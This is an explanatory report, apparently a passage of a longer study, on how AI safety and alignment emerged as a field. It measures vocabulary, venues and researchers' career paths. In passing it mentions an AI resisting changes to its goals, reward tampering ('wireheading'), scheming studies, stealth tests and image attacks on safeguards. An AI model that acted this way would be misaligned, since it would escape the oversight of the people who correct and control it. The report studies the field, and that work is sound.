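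The change is visible in the papers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described most earlier alignment research as narrow or speculative. It proposed working directly on a general language model and training it to be helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022 OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, described models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". By 2026 the word could simply name a stage of production. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines that stage as finding the model π that maximises the average of

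r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is a score for how much people would like the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty. The score r can reward refusing to help build a weapon, but also politeness or tidy formatting, so researchers can do "alignment tuning" in this sense without any interest in the dangers that worried MIRI.

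Jha and colleagues found three aims behind the word "alignment". An AI system may count as aligned if it reliably does the task its users set, if it does not worsen harmful trends in society, or if it does not pursue goals that lead it to take control from people. These aims can conflict. Making a language model less prone to invent facts makes it more reliable, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that this also makes a potentially dangerous system more capable.

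Other critics doubt that "alignment" has a settled meaning. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) calls it a placeholder for an ideal that few would oppose but that has no shared definition. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 alignment papers and concluded that the literature rarely addresses what human values are or whose values should count. An essay in the online magazine Reboot complained that much alignment work amounted to building a product people would pay for. *Alignment and safety, part one* quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

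This matters for any count of AI safety papers, since alignment training was the second-largest subdomain in the three-conference count. It is also evidence for import, because machine learning took up a name that people outside it had promoted. According to the LessWrong comment on the word's history, nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. But this does not prove that machine learning borrowed the ideas along with the name. An analyst could test that by checking whether papers on preference training cite the earlier alignment literature.

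### What people mean by "AI safety"

"AI safety" is just as ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the definition that researchers would give if asked from the one they follow in practice, and describe three conceptions of the field:

- The Safety Conception covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception covers only or mainly catastrophic risks from future systems.
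- The Engineering Conception covers work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

Many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that what these researchers do in practice often fits one of the other conceptions. For example, a 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasized long-term risks and rare, extreme risks in its definition of machine learning safety research.

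The choice of conception determines which papers belong to the field. A study of racial bias in face recognition fits the Safety Conception but not usually the Catastrophic Conception. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would resist changes to its goals fits both, but it does not fit the Engineering Conception because it uses no engineering methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception partly because it explains why philosophical work on power-seeking and technical work on detecting unusual inputs belong to one field. They also expect it to reduce harm by bringing more kinds of expert into decisions. These are reasons for people to use the phrase in a particular way, but someone studying publications needs to know how it is already used.

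Companies have also broadened the meaning of the phrase. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked the word "safety" in OpenAI's web articles. The word was rare from 2016 to 2018 and had a mostly technical sense in 2019, when OpenAI released a set of test environments named Safety Gym. Its use rose fivefold in 2023–2024, when it increasingly appeared beside words such as "risk" and "committee".

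### Measuring a word's use

The simplest measure is a term share, the percentage of papers that contain a word. If authors use the word for only one topic,

term share = topic share × naming rate,

where the naming rate is the proportion of papers on the topic that use the word. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers in 2018 are about training models on human preferences and that two of them say "alignment". In 2024, 80 of 1,000 papers are about the topic and 60 say "alignment". The term share has grown 30-fold, from 0.2% to 6%. The topic itself has grown only fourfold. The remaining factor of 7.5 comes from the naming rate, which rose from 10% to 75%.

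To calculate this, an analyst needs a way to recognise the topic without the word, such as a language model that classifies abstracts by content. Even then, an abstract may mention alignment only as background. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to extract each claim an abstract makes about the paper's own contribution, then grouping those claims across years. Applied to six years of papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, the method showed a shift from classic language tasks towards reasoning and work with images. Karimov and colleagues say this shift is less clear in counts of keywords or whole abstracts.

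Detecting when an existing word is reused with a new meaning requires a measure of its context. *SciEvo* (2024), a dataset of two million papers, links keywords that occur together in each period and uses those links to compute an embedding for every keyword. Embeddings from different periods have no common orientation, so *SciEvo* rotates them to match before comparing them. If "alignment" moved from near "translation" to near "human feedback", its meaning would have changed even if its frequency had not.

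### Log-odds ratios

To find the words that distinguish two sets of papers, analysts often compare odds. If a word occurs a times among the A words of one set and b times among the B words of the other, the log-odds ratio is

ln[ (a / (A − a)) / (b / (B − b)) ].

It is 0 when the word is equally common in both sets. Suppose each set contains 10,000 words.

| Word | Uses in safety papers | Uses in ethics papers | Log-odds ratio | Ratio ÷ standard error |
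|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 80 | 10 | 2.09 | 6.2 |
| Wireheading | 8 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.0 |
| Explanation | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

"Reward" and "wireheading" (when a system tampers with its own reward signal) are each about eight times as common in the safety papers, so their ratios are almost the same. But one more use of "wireheading" in an ethics paper would roughly halve its odds ratio, while one more use of "reward" would barely matter. Dividing by the standard error, which is about √(1/a + 1/b), accounts for this. A word that never occurs in one set would have an infinite ratio, so analysts first add a small number to every count.

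### Alignment research in 2022

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made the first large map of the field based on its texts, in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They analysed 707 papers from arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, and 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum. Output on the two sites had grown from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400 since 2017.

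They computed an embedding from each item's title and abstract, then had software sort the items into five clusters. The researchers named the clusters themselves after looking at the most prolific authors and the most common words:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reward;
- alignment foundations, on the basic concepts and mathematics;
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
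- AI governance;
- value alignment, on learning what people want.

Papers in the two applied clusters, agent and tool alignment, appeared mostly on arXiv, while those in the three more theoretical clusters appeared mostly on the forum. Berkeley professors such as Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell were among the most prolific authors in agent alignment. The leading authors in alignment foundations, which Kirchner and colleagues identified as the field's historical origin, were forum writers such as Stuart Armstrong and Scott Garrabrant.

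This fits a field with sources both inside and outside machine learning. However, the division between the sites was gradual, and some of it may come from differences in style between forum posts and abstracts. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledged that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective and that similar wording does not imply similar methods.

They then trained a classifier to separate the alignment papers on arXiv from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.75, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

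Alignment papers were therefore recognisable from their titles and abstracts, but they overlapped considerably with the work they built on. Two features of the test probably made them look less distinct than they were. First, the team's list of alignment papers was incomplete, so some of the cited papers may have been alignment papers too. Second, the embeddings came from SPECTER, a model trained to give similar numbers to papers that cite one another, which moves alignment papers closer to the papers they cite.

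The contrast looked sharper when the team scored a wider range of AI papers, drawn from arXiv's general AI section. Most scored near 0%, and a smaller group scored near 100%. A fair test of distinctness would also need a control specialty, such as graph neural networks.

### Safety and ethics papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. Since no peer-reviewed conference was devoted to AI safety, the safety papers came from an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and from a list of 35 organisations and various individual researchers.

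Words found almost only in the ethics papers concerned racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse, meaning a person's ability to challenge an automated decision. Those found almost only in the safety papers included "catastrophic", "backdoor" and interpretability terms such as "sparse autoencoder". Log-odds ratios for common words linked ethics with bias, fairness and people, and safety with reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and robustness.

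Most of these common safety words also belong to mainstream machine learning. That could mean safety is close to machine learning, but the sampling also contributed, because the list of organisations included Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, and the safety set contains papers on general subjects such as continual learning. A word is distinctive only relative to the comparison set, so comparing safety with machine learning would produce a different list.

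Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures were converging. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the embedding for safety papers moves from (1, 0) in one year to (0.8, 0.6) in a later one, while the embedding for ethics papers stays at (0, 1). The similarity between the two groups then rises from 0 to 0.6.

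That figure does not show which group moved, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared each year's safety papers with the average ethics paper of all years, and each year's ethics papers with the average safety paper. In the example, safety moved towards ethics. The safety papers' similarity to the ethics average rises from 0 to 0.6, while the ethics papers' similarity to the safety average, which is (0.9, 0.3), stays at 0.32.

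In the real papers too, the two literatures grew more similar over time, with safety papers moving towards the ethics average. This may be because both groups began to study language models. If so, the direction of the shift partly depends on how many recent papers each average contains, and the shift could have happened without safety papers taking up ethical questions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also have made everyone's prose more alike in recent years. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) provides evidence of such a change in style. A set of 20 words that AI tools favour rose from 0.240% of the words in arXiv abstracts in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025, with the increase coming after 2022. Their frequency also more than doubled in the main text of papers, so using full papers instead of abstracts would not avoid the problem.

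These words are still a tiny part of any abstract, and their effect on the embeddings is unknown. An analyst could measure whether unrelated subjects, such as AI safety and computer graphics, became more similar over the same years. If they did, style or some other general trend would explain part of the convergence. Any increase in similarity before ChatGPT's release is unlikely to come from AI writing.

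A closer reading of abstracts suggests that the convergence has limits. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields can study the same topic for different purposes. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

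The growing similarity is consistent with the divided co-authorship that Roytburg and Miller reported, because two groups can both write about language models, benchmarks and regulation without writing papers together.

### Comparing safety with machine learning

No study has applied this method to AI safety and mainstream machine learning over time. Such a study would need papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in place of the ethics papers, and other specialties as controls.

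Under secession, early safety papers should read much like other machine learning papers, and later ones less so. Under import, their wording should be unfamiliar at first and become more similar later. If AI safety grew as a specialty inside machine learning, its distance from the average should be similar to that of the controls throughout.

The spread of the word "alignment" would make the result harder to interpret. When machine learning researchers adopt safety researchers' vocabulary, the two literatures become more similar even if safety researchers have changed nothing. Comparing each group's papers with the other group's average from a fixed early period, such as 2016 to 2018, would show whose vocabulary had changed. If the similarity stopped rising when the test was repeated without papers on preference training, the convergence would have come mainly from one technique that both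 groups call alignment.

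## Dating the first forums, workshops, conferences and journals

Venues are the easiest of the four marks of a field to place on a timeline, because a forum or conference has an opening date, while vocabulary changes gradually. Interpreting them is harder, because some kinds of venue have much stricter requirements for authors than others.

A workshop, which is a short meeting attached to a larger conference, shows that people are interested in a subject, but it requires little commitment because they can usually expand a workshop paper and publish it elsewhere. An archival venue keeps a permanent, citable version of each paper, and researchers cannot publish the same work in another journal or at another conference, such as NeurIPS or ICML. A separate archival venue that continues year after year is therefore evidence that the subject has become an independent field. If a general conference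 creates a special track for the subject, that is evidence that an existing field is absorbing it, because the organisers have made room for it in their own programme.

| First date | Venue | Type | Archival | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Agent Foundations Forum | Online forum | No | Alignment |
| 2018 | AIES and FAccT | Conferences | Yes | AI ethics |
| October 2018 | AI Alignment Forum | Online forum | No | Alignment |
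| By 2021 | Workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI | Parts of general conferences | Usually not | AI safety |
| 2022 | ML Safety at NeurIPS | Workshop | Usually not | AI safety |
| 2023 | Safe and Robust AI at AAAI | Special track | Yes | Safety and robustness |
| February 2023 | SaTML | Conference | Yes | Security, privacy and fairness of machine learning |
| February 2025 | IASEAI | Conference | From 2026 | AI safety and AI ethics |
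| February 2025 | AI Alignment at AAAI | Special track | Yes | Alignment |
| 2025 | ODYSSEY | Conference | Reviewed proceedings | Alignment, mainly mathematical |
| September 2026 | Alignment Journal | Journal, by invitation at first | Yes | Alignment, mainly theoretical |

Workshops are harder to date than forums, conferences or journals, because a series can change its name or organisers and its website may describe only one edition. An analyst should look for the first call for papers in each series, including the safety workshops at IJCAI, ICML and ICLR.

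### The forums

The Alignment Forum, successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, opened as a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched on 29 October, according to the EA Forum. The founders' first priority was to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned AI. They wanted a place where leading alignment researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn to contribute.

The Alignment Forum selects its members instead of selecting individual papers as a conference does. According to Transformer, writers become members by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. A professor with no history on LessWrong can submit a paper to NeurIPS but can't expect to join the forum straight away. Membership therefore shows who belongs to the community more directly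 than a conference programme, although it is weak evidence of the quality of any particular post.

### Workshops and tracks inside general conferences

Some workshops publish their papers. SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* invited papers on safety engineering, ethical design and regulation by November 2022, and promised to publish them on CEUR-WS, a site for workshop proceedings. Papers published there can enter citation databases, so this workshop is a little more like an independent venue than one that only displays posters.

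Some workshops mix safety with neighbouring subjects. The *List of accepted papers* for SoLaR, a workshop at NeurIPS, includes talks on interpretability and on attacks that use images to get around a model's safeguards, as well as a talk on designing AI for a culturally rich world and another on AI and the law. Counting every workshop with some safety content will show more and earlier interest in the subject than counting only workshops named after it.

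AAAI has the clearest record of absorbing AI safety research. The *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* described the track as new for 2023. Its topics included safe control, uncertainty and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Alignment was not listed. In 2024 the track was named "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", according to CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. By 2025 AAAI had a track called "AI Alignment", and it published that track's papers in a separate 586-page issue of the conference proceedings (AAAI, 2025). AAAI's safety track dates from 2023 if these are one track with changing names, or from 2025 if the alignment track is a different one.

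The alignment track has continued. The computer science bibliography dblp lists its papers from the 2026 conference (*40th AAAI 2026*, 2026). In its call for 2027, AAAI (2026) expanded the list of keywords from 12 to 22 and added the problem of overseeing AI systems that do AI research. It said the track should put alignment problems "on the same level" as research on AI capabilities.

Yet the track also has some features of a separate venue. In its call for 2026, AAAI (2025) ruled out transfers between the main track and the alignment track, so authors have to choose one. Reviewers also consider how a paper fits within "the field of AI Alignment" and whether it engages with earlier approaches. A machine learning researcher with a useful method but no knowledge of the alignment literature would be at a disadvantage. AAAI has thus made alignment part of its conference while treating it as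 a field with its own body of work.

A track can also later become a separate conference. AAAI says it has "incubated numerous AI sub-disciplines and conferences", and it runs AIES jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). After two conferences, it is too early to tell whether the alignment track will stay inside AAAI or become its own conference.

### Conferences outside the general ones

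AI ethics has had two archival conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. By July 2025, AIES had published 833 papers and FAccT 937, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. AIES held its eighth annual meeting in Madrid (AIES, 2025). The Alignment Forum also opened in 2018 and gave AI safety researchers a lasting venue, but it did not produce formal publications.

One likely reason is that lawyers and social scientists who study AI usually work at universities, where formal publications count towards jobs and promotion. Many alignment researchers worked for non-profits or on grants from donors who already read the forums, so they had less to gain from a formal venue.

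When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected their data in July 2025, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Three newer conferences may have changed that.

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is the oldest of the three. Papernot (2022) announced it in May 2022 and hoped it would help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". The first meeting took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023, and the fourth in Munich in March 2026. IEEE (2023) published the proceedings of the first, so SaTML is both recurring and archival. But IEEE listed privacy, fairness and accountability among its subjects, along with attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. SaTML is therefore an AI safety conference only under a broad definition, although some of its work on adversarial robustness would count under a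 narrower one.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part. People could attend only by invitation, after submitting a statement of interest or an abstract, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, Forbes reported in *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. It was also more formal, with AAAI Press processing the accepted papers, handling copyright and registering a permanent identifier for each one.

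The proceedings of IASEAI (2026) contain 58 items, dated July 2026. One proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and another tests whether advanced models can act stealthily. The rest include work comparing AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact, work on predicting foot complications in diabetic patients, and Roytburg and Miller's study of the gap between safety and ethics. IASEAI thus brings safety and ethics researchers together rather than serving safety researchers alone.

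ODYSSEY comes closest to contradicting Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. It was the 2025 meeting in a conference series run by ILIAD, an organisation for mathematical research on alignment. According to the Alignment Journal, a sister project of ILIAD, reviewers assessed manuscripts for the proceedings and wrote public summaries of the accepted ones. ODYSSEY was therefore a peer-reviewed conference on part of AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding still holds for conferences on the whole of AI safety, since SaTML and IASEAI cover wider subjects and AAAI's alignment track belongs to a general conference.

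### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal's founders argue that no existing venue suits alignment research well. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problem, and machine learning conferences favour short-term capability gains over long-term understanding. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication that would help their careers. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts receive deep expert review.

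The founders want to fix this partly by paying reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. They tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a public account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Each paper cost about $850, for an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each plus one abstract. The founders admit that academics may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

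In September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its editors and began inviting selected authors to submit papers. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI; Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind; and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. Hadfield-Menell is thus helping to build both a separate venue for alignment research and a place for it within a general conference.

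The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. The editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They will normally reject benchmark papers, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A reader of the journal's first announcement objected that "theoretical AI safety" would be a better name for this scope.

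These rules would exclude much of the safety research at the general conferences, which include little work on agent foundations, one of the journal's central topics. The journal will probably take more papers from the forums than from NeurIPS. Its founders also want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, partly to increase "academic integration". A separate journal can therefore make a field more independent while also connecting it to the rest of academia.

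### Which date would count as a split?

The same list of venues gives five different answers, depending on what a split requires.

| What a split requires | Date |
|---|---|
| A forum where alignment researchers write mainly for one another | About 2015 |
| A recurring archival conference on safety, broadly defined | 2023 (SaTML) |
| A peer-reviewed conference devoted to alignment | 2025 (ODYSSEY) |
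| An archival journal for alignment | 2026 at the earliest |
| Researchers publishing in separate venues instead of the general conferences | Not yet |

The 2015 launch of the first dedicated venue, a forum for the people around MIRI, is the weakest evidence that AI safety split from machine learning. Most of those people had come from outside machine learning, so nobody had to leave NeurIPS to join the forum.

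The 2023 date depends on counting attacks on machine learning systems, and defences against them, as safety research. Many people who study these attacks come from computer security, so SaTML might show that machine learning security separated from machine learning while alignment research did not. The 2025 and 2026 dates avoid this problem because ODYSSEY and the Alignment Journal are about alignment itself. But both are new and cover only the more theoretical alignment research, and a single conference or issue would not make either a lasting venue.

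Only the last requirement matches what sociologists of science would recognise as secession. The record so far suggests that AI safety has not seceded, since its share of papers at the general conferences has kept rising. By the same test, AI ethics would date from 2018 only if its researchers had stopped publishing at general conferences when AIES and FAccT began, and the founding dates alone cannot show that.

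The order in which the venues appeared best fits the import explanation. Alignment researchers had their own forum first, workshops at general conferences were regular by 2021, and an alignment track followed in 2025. Research on robustness and safe control fits the specialisation explanation better, because it entered AAAI in 2023 under its own name, with no mention of alignment.

The date also depends on which event an analyst counts. IASEAI first met in February 2025, but its proceedings date from July 2026. An analyst comparing fields should use the same kind of event for each, such as the first published proceedings.

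### How the community made and spread knowledge

Much of the AI safety community's work happened outside anything that a table of venues would include. In their 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues called it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four parts of its activity:

- online forums and career advice, which brought in new members;
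- forecasts of when AI would reach particular abilities;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforced one another. They imagine a computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, then finds the forums. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. This person could influence how a company trains its models without publishing at a safety venue.

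In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, supported many people and organisations in the AI safety community. The exchange went bankrupt within a year and the fund dissolved, but the community survived. Its network of forums and careers had made it less dependent on any one donor than a single institute would have been.

Dating the field from its conferences misses most of this activity and places the field's beginning too late. But Ahmed and colleagues studied people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and concern about human extinction. Their account is much less informative about researchers who came to safety through robustness or control engineering and may never have read the forums.

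### The dispute over publishing outside peer review

The usual argument for avoiding journals and conferences is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compared to three years in other areas. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend that time writing papers.

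Supporters of the forums also point to the quality of discussion there. Transformer describes the exchanges on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as detailed, quick and in good faith, qualities that formal review often lacks. Reviewing for computer science conferences is unpaid and difficult, and some reviewers hand the work to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned. ICML has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win praise from AI reviewers.

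Most of this applies to all of machine learning. Adam Gleave, founder of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. But AI safety has more researchers who think they have only a few years left.

Critics worry that safety research published outside academic venues gets too little scrutiny. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to see its writers as overconfident beginners. Safety researchers outside academia told him that they were too busy to write for machine learning venues and that nobody wanted to. If Krueger is right, the academics best able to find mistakes in these researchers' work may never read it.

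Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' distrust of the community to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but also called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some natural language processing researchers to take up mechanistic interpretability. So the researchers who complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods work in a field that has been moving closer to the newcomers' own. This is how import would look to researchers in the older field, who would see newcomers bring students and money before learning the literature.

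A paper quoted by Transformer warns that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. A small, close-knit group of researchers who already believe scheming is likely may read too much into ambiguous results. Peer review would help only if the reviewers came from outside that group, which is one reason the Alignment Journal wants reviewers from other disciplines.

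A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that company research published outside peer review can still have gatekeepers.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research cited in comments on proposed AI rules. Preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%, so regulators received a lot of research before reviewers had approved it. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow, since many were recent. Companies, academics and other commenters did not differ reliably in how much they relied on preprints. The figures cover AI research in general, so they are not evidence that safety researchers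 bypass review more than others do.

The most direct data on how alignment researchers check their claims come from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026 by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University. Navaie planned to study at least 30 alignment papers but has so far reported only a pilot of ten, which he coded alone. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

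Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. With ten papers, the evidence is weaker than that. When an analyst finds no cases in n papers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval he used is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For ten papers, the upper limit is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. Although none of the ten cited independent verification, more than a quarter of alignment papers could still do so, if the ten are a random sample. If the full study also found none in 30 papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

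The measure also misses any replication published after the paper, because the paper cannot cite it. The pilot has no comparison group, and machine learning papers also rarely cite an outside audit of their main claim. A study would need to code both AI safety and machine learning papers before blaming the rarity of these citations on the forums or the field's insularity.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that claims about the safety of the most capable models gain scientific legitimacy at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, and that reviewers there should first demand reproducible evidence. It notes that companies cite NeurIPS research in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its risks. If safety claims gain their authority at NeurIPS, researchers have a strong reason to keep publishing there,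 even if they can discuss their work faster on a forum.

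## Tracking where researchers came from and where they moved

Determining whether AI safety formed by secession requires knowing what the field's members did before and after they joined it. The opening dates of safety venues don't show this, and no systematic study has traced these careers. Methods can be borrowed from neighbouring fields, and there is partial evidence in conference papers, staff counts, surveys of training programmes and news reports.

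### The procedure

1. Give each author a single identity by matching names, identifiers and co-authors across databases.
2. List all the author's papers by date, including those on other subjects, with the topic and employer for each.
3. Find the author's first AI safety paper, under a stated definition.
4. Sort the authors by what they had published before it.

This produces three groups:

- Converts had already published in machine learning. Secession and specialisation both predict many of them among the field's first members. Under secession they then give up other machine learning research, and under specialisation they continue with both.
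- Entrants from other disciplines had published only elsewhere, for example in philosophy or physics. Many of them among the first members would be evidence of import.
- Newcomers had published nothing before their first safety paper. They are weak evidence for any path, because every growing field recruits students. Their co-authors are more informative. If a student's co-authors all work in machine learning, the student probably trained there.

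The earliest authors matter most. Once a field has jobs and training programmes, most new members join it directly, however it began.

A researcher's group also depends on how far back the analyst looks. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving led a team at DeepMind that worked on safety, and had earlier co-led a project on neural theorem proving at Google Brain. Before that, he worked on computational physics and geometry for employers including the film studio Pixar. An analyst would class him as a convert based on his work just before safety, but as an entrant from another discipline based on his first jobs.

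*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) formalizes the procedure. It labels authors by subfield in each year they publish, and counts a migration whenever the label changes from one active year to the next. Its inflow rate is the share of a subfield's authors who have just migrated into it or started their careers there. A study of AI safety should report migrants and new authors separately, because either group could account for most of a given inflow rate.

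The number of researchers who moved in each direction also matters, and a net flow doesn't show it. Li and colleagues found a net flow of 241 authors from computer vision and pattern recognition into AI, which could mean 241 arrivals and no departures, or 1,241 arrivals and 1,000 departures.

### A worked example with 100 authors

Suppose 100 people published their first AI safety paper in 2022, and an analyst checks what they published over the next three years.

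| Group | Authors | Safety and other machine learning | Only safety | No later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts | 45 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| Entrants from other disciplines | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Newcomers | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 28 | 21 |

Twenty-eight people went on to publish only about safety. Nineteen of them had never published in machine learning before 2022, so only the other nine, all converts, could have left that field. Those nine are 20% of the 45 converts.

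The share of converts who left other machine learning research is uncertain because six of the 45 have no later papers. These six may have given up research, or may be doing safety work at a company that does not release it. If all six were doing only unpublished safety work, 15 of the 45 converts (33%) would have left other machine learning research. The analyst should therefore report a range of 20% to 33%.

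As with citations, that range needs to be compared with the figure for a control specialty. If 25% of the people who took up graph neural networks in 2022 also dropped their earlier subjects, the share who did so in safety would not be unusual.

Two-thirds of the converts published on both safety and other machine learning topics, which fits specialisation. But 2022 is late in the field's history, so an analyst would also want the same table for 2012 and 2017. If most of the 2012 group had come from philosophy or had no academic publications, the field would have started with people from outside machine learning research and grown later as machine learning researchers specialised in safety.

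### A study of language researchers

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), a similar study, examined whether natural language processing (NLP) researchers were leaving their own conferences for general machine learning ones.

Jurgens collected 141,710 papers from 23 venues and used a language model to identify those about NLP, without telling it where they were published. The main analysis followed 4,181 established researchers. Each had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, making up at least half of their output, and at least one more since.

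Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of these researchers' papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points on average. The share in the main programmes of NLP conferences fell by 19.2 points, while the share in a newer second tier at the same conferences rose by 14.8. Jurgens compared the same people in both periods, so the change was not due to new authors. A further analysis attributed it more to changing habits about where to publish than to changing research topics.

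New researchers moved further toward general machine learning conferences. Among those who wrote at least three NLP papers as first author, the share who published mostly at these conferences rose from 5% of those who started in 2019 to 21% of those who started in 2024.

NLP researchers are moving towards general machine learning, even though NLP had its own conferences long before AI safety did. A field with its own venues will therefore not necessarily keep drifting away from its neighbours.

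The same design would need changes to work for AI safety. The three general conferences accepted only 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021, so very few people could have written three of them. An analyst would have to add workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, or include people with only one paper.

Short careers also limit this kind of tracking. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) traced how transport researchers changed subjects between 1967 and 2025. Only 3,537 of 168,090 authors (2%) had published in at least three five-year periods, the minimum needed to tell whether someone who left a subject later returned. Most AI safety papers at the three conferences are less than three years old, so such long publication histories will be rare among their authors.

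### Errors in career records

Mistakes in matching names put authors in the wrong group. If a database merges a student who writes about safety with a vision researcher of the same name, the student looks like a convert instead of a newcomer. Splitting one person's papers between two records can make a convert look like a newcomer. If this happened to five converts in the example, the totals would change from 45 converts and 40 newcomers to 40 converts and 45 newcomers. Jurgens reduced these errors by combining author identifiers from several databases, and matched people by name and co-authors only when the match was unambiguous.

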